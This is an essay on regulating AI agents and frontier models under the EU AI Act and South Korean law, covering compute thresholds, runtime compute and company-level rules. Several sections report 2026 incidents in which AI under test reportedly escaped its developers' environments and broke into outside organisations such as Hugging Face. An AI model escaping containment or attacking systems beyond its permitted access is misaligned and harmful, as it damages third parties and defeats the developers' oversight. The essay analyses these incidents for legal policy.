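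The EU's model rules do partly account for agents. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates models as posing systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also consider how their models might act as part of an agent, so the developer of the planning model has to consider that customers might let the model spend money.

A model's developer doesn't know which other models and tools a customer will combine with it. Under the AI Act, the company that chooses them has transparency duties for an ordinary agent, but has to manage the agent's risks only if it is high-risk. For a general purchasing agent, the Act may give nobody a duty to test the models and tools together.

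Agents also make it harder to investigate accidents. As 김 reported from the November seminar in Seoul, Jeong Jun-hwa pointed out that an agent can make and carry out many decisions quickly, so investigators may struggle to find the step that went wrong. A model that worked properly when the developer supplied it may also have become faulty after further training or an update.

Jeong also noted that if staff check an agent's work only at the end, the harm may already have happened, but if they approve every step, the agent saves little effort. Jeong suggested separating tasks that need approval in advance from tasks the agent can do alone. The company running the agent can best make that division because it knows whether a mistaken order would cost €20 or €2 million.

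CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* predicts a harder problem, in which billions of agents merge, split and dissolve so quickly that nobody can tell which AI caused a particular harm. It compares this to the problem that the corporation solved by giving a large enterprise a registered name and assets that a claimant could sue for. A regulator can start with the Korean firm in the case of the purchasing agent, but that would work less well if agents from a dozen companies had negotiated with one another and none had caused the harm alone.

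### Computing power used at runtime

A model uses computing power every time it produces an answer. A common approximation is:

runtime compute ≈ 2 · P · T

P is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens the model processes, including any reasoning the user does not see. The table uses a model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 10^25 FLOP in every row.

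| How a customer uses the model | Tokens | Runtime compute |
|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 1,000 | 2 × 10^14 FLOP |
| One long attempt at a hard problem | 1 million | 2 × 10^17 FLOP |
| 300 long attempts at the same problem | 300 million | 6 × 10^19 FLOP |

Repeated attempts can make a large difference when it is easy to check whether one has worked. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a protected server on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Real attempts tend to fail for similar reasons, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still make an unreliable tool useful.

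Regulators could not solve this problem by adding runtime compute to training compute, because the 300 attempts use only about 0.0006% as much compute as training did. Runtime compute would need a separate, far lower threshold, which would also cover many harmless uses, such as a long search for a better delivery route.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use OpenAI's o1, released shortly after the veto of California's SB 1047, to illustrate the weakness of training thresholds. OpenAI trained o1 to reason before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

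With an API, the developer sets the maximum amount of reasoning and the customer usually chooses how much to pay for. A customer who downloads the weights controls both. A law about models can partly address this by requiring the developer to test its model with as much runtime compute as a determined attacker could afford. The developer would need to repeat the test as computing got cheaper, even if the model had not changed. A law about systems can instead require the firm offering the product to limit how long the product works on suspicious requests, but this would not constrain an attacker who runs the weights privately.

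### What training thresholds are good for

Despite these problems, a training-compute threshold has practical advantages. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues that, for a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with ability and is relatively easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold also spares small developers, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

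Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that compute will stay easy to define. Developers once used roughly 99% of training compute for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later training used 10% to 20%, and many expected that share to grow. A regulator also has to decide whether to count the compute used for a failed run that the developer restarts from a saved version, or for an experimental technique that produced no improvement.

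They also ask what should happen if models keep learning after release. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model then learns from 100 billion tokens of customer conversations a day. That adds 6 × 10^22 FLOP a day by the formula for training compute. The model would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold after about 83 days, even if the conversations had taught it nothing dangerous.

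Caputo (2025) argued that the era of scaling up pretraining was ending, with serious consequences for rules that rely on it. Longer reasoning and less compute-intensive kinds of training can improve models whether or not that forecast is right, so the objection to training thresholds does not depend on it.

As computing gets cheaper, models that trail the leaders also cross any fixed threshold. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Commission can amend the EU thresholds to account for more efficient algorithms and hardware, while California's frontier AI law requires only an annual reassessment. It wants the US Congress to ask the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for a definition that is based on capabilities relevant to the risks and changes as models do.

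Testing models for dangerous abilities would measure something closer to the danger, but a regulator first has to know which models to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. A rule that applied only after a model had shown a dangerous ability would also come too late to warn the government.

Training compute therefore seems more useful for deciding which developers to examine first than for deciding which models are safe. The EU's rebuttable presumption is closer to the first use than Korea's fixed minimum is.

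### Models that never leave the laboratory

In 2026, several developers disclosed that AI they were testing had broken into outside organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, besides the Google incident and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. These incidents happened during the developers' own testing, before any customer was involved.

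On 29 August, less than four weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed its first requests for information. Zhang reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

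On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

Whether the AI Act covers the incidents is disputed. The Act leaves research models out of its definition of a general-purpose AI model and exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, also quotes an unnamed Commission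 official who took a different view. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why regulators would want the power, but it does not show that the EU Act gives it to them. Article 2 applies the model rules to providers that place models on the EU market, and hacking a company does not supply the model to anyone. Under Article 4 of the Korean Act, by contrast, the test is whether there is an effect on the market.

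The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that the test entered those conditions once the AI reached Hugging Face's live servers. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

Calling the agent a system that the developer had put into service would not help much either. Scannell thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to say this of an agent that escapes during development. Even if the Commission won that argument, it would establish duties for the system, but the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk belongs to the provider of the model.

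The Commission has a better case if the escaped AI was a version of a model already on the market. Its guidelines treat later training as work on the same model, and Article 55 requires the provider to keep assessing risks throughout the model's life. The people who spoke to Bloomberg similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the developer released the model only after the incident, the Commission could at least ask whether the risk assessment for release took the escape into account.

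The developer's case is strongest for a model it never releases. Perversely, a company that considers a model too dangerous to sell could then have fewer duties than a company that sells a safer one. The unreleased model may still be able to attack other companies from inside the laboratory.

Some lawyers read the Act more broadly than Scannell does. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act's scope. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

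The location of such an incident would be less of a problem under South Korean law. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in California and broke into a company in Seoul, the effects in South Korea could bring the developer's conduct within Article 4. But the developer could argue that it had not "provided" any AI, and so was not an AI business operator. Replacing "system" with "model" in Article 32 would not remove that argument.

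Some US states have begun to regulate the stages before deployment. Zhang notes that California counts later training towards a model's total compute and that an Illinois law names development as one of the activities that trigger its duties. The main disclosure duties still apply when a developer deploys a model, but assessments of internal use and annual outside audits can cover some earlier activity. Zhang expects the law to develop a category of "quasi-provider" for companies that are still training or testing a model.

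### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question of release by regulating large AI developers as companies. The law would cover a developer if, for example, its total annual spending on AI research or computing passed a certain level. The developer's duties would then cover its activities as a whole, including the training and internal use of models it might never sell.

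These duties could cover risks that are not properties of any particular model. A company might have to protect secret training methods that would help a competitor build a dangerous model, or watch for employees who could sabotage its internal safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to financial services and insurance, where US regulators supervise companies whose products change quickly.

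This approach has a clear advantage for the 2026 testing incidents because OpenAI or Anthropic would already be under supervision when a test began. The regulator would not have to show that the AI had reached the market, and it could ask about network controls before an escape as well as after one. Total spending on computing would also include the compute used to run models, which a training threshold leaves out.

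Company-based rules work less well for the purchasing agent. The four model developers might all be large enough for the law to cover, but the Korean firm that combined their models probably would not be. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose company-based rules as the only form of AI regulation, and they leave open what the law should require of the companies it covers.

A low spending threshold would cover more small laboratories with capable models, but also large companies that spend heavily on harmless uses of AI, such as sorting photographs. For foreign developers, MSIT or the Commission would need reliable figures on worldwide spending, and would have to decide how to treat subsidiaries, joint ventures and donated computing time.

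ITIF objects to the use of company size elsewhere in the Korean Act, where sales and user thresholds determine which companies must appoint a domestic representative. It wants lawmakers to remove those thresholds and apply stricter oversight only to high-impact systems, whether the provider is Korean or foreign. It argues that regulation should depend on risk rather than a company's size or location. This approach would suit a hiring tool, whose risks depend on its use, but would be harder to apply to a laboratory whose model does not have a use yet.

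A law can also combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above USD 500 million. Small laboratories therefore avoid much of the paperwork, no matter how capable their models are.

The US executive branch is considering another company-level arrangement, in which frontier developers would belong to a self-regulatory organisation. According to Lawfare, its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The main criticisms are that industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would stifle innovation. Lawfare argues that careful governance design could reduce both risks. Capture seems a particularly serious risk in this field, because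 the few companies with the relevant expertise would also be the ones under supervision.

### One category of operator, or several?

Park concludes from South Korea's experience that countries should separate the rules for underlying AI from the rules for products and services built on it. Park also wants the law to distinguish between the companies in the supply chain. Park thinks a country that wants flexible rules should adopt international industry standards instead of leaving it vague what the duties are or who owes them.

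Part of the argument is that harms from AI products are hard to separate from the ordinary harms of each industry. If the Korean firm turned its assistant into a diagnostic tool, the health authorities would already have views on misdiagnosis, patient consent and staff training. They would not need to know how the US developer had secured its training cluster. A frontier AI regulator could deal with that question once, on behalf of all industries.

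Separate rules would also put duties on the companies that control each part. For example, a hospital can decide whether a doctor reviews every result, and a rule addressed to the hospital could require that review.

The drawback of separate rules for models and systems is that the law needs a boundary between the two. The US developer might sell its model with a content filter, a search tool and a standard agent, and a customer might replace half of them. The EU has separate duties for each, and the Commission still had to write long guidelines on who becomes a provider.

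Korea's single category of AI business operator has some advantages. Naver both develops models and offers services, and a start-up may begin with an API and train its own model two years later. Neither has to move from one legal regime to another when its business changes. MSIT can also adjust the division of work through guidelines as the industry develops, without waiting for the National Assembly. When an agent depends on several companies, a duty on all of them could give each a reason to share logs and report faults.

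But when every company shares a duty, each can easily leave it to another. The Korean firm may assume that the US developer has tested the model with payment tools, while the developer assumes that the firm has. Under the single category, who owes the frontier duties also depends on guidance that a court can reject, and the category does not cover a company that says it provides no AI to anyone.

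The category works better for duties that any operator can perform than for duties that need special access. Any company that offers a chatbot can tell people that they are talking to AI. But only the developer can examine the training run, and only the company operating an agent can decide what it may buy without asking. If South Korea amended Article 32 to name the developer, it would have to define developers by what they train, whether or not they provide the result to anyone, in order to cover the laboratory incidents.
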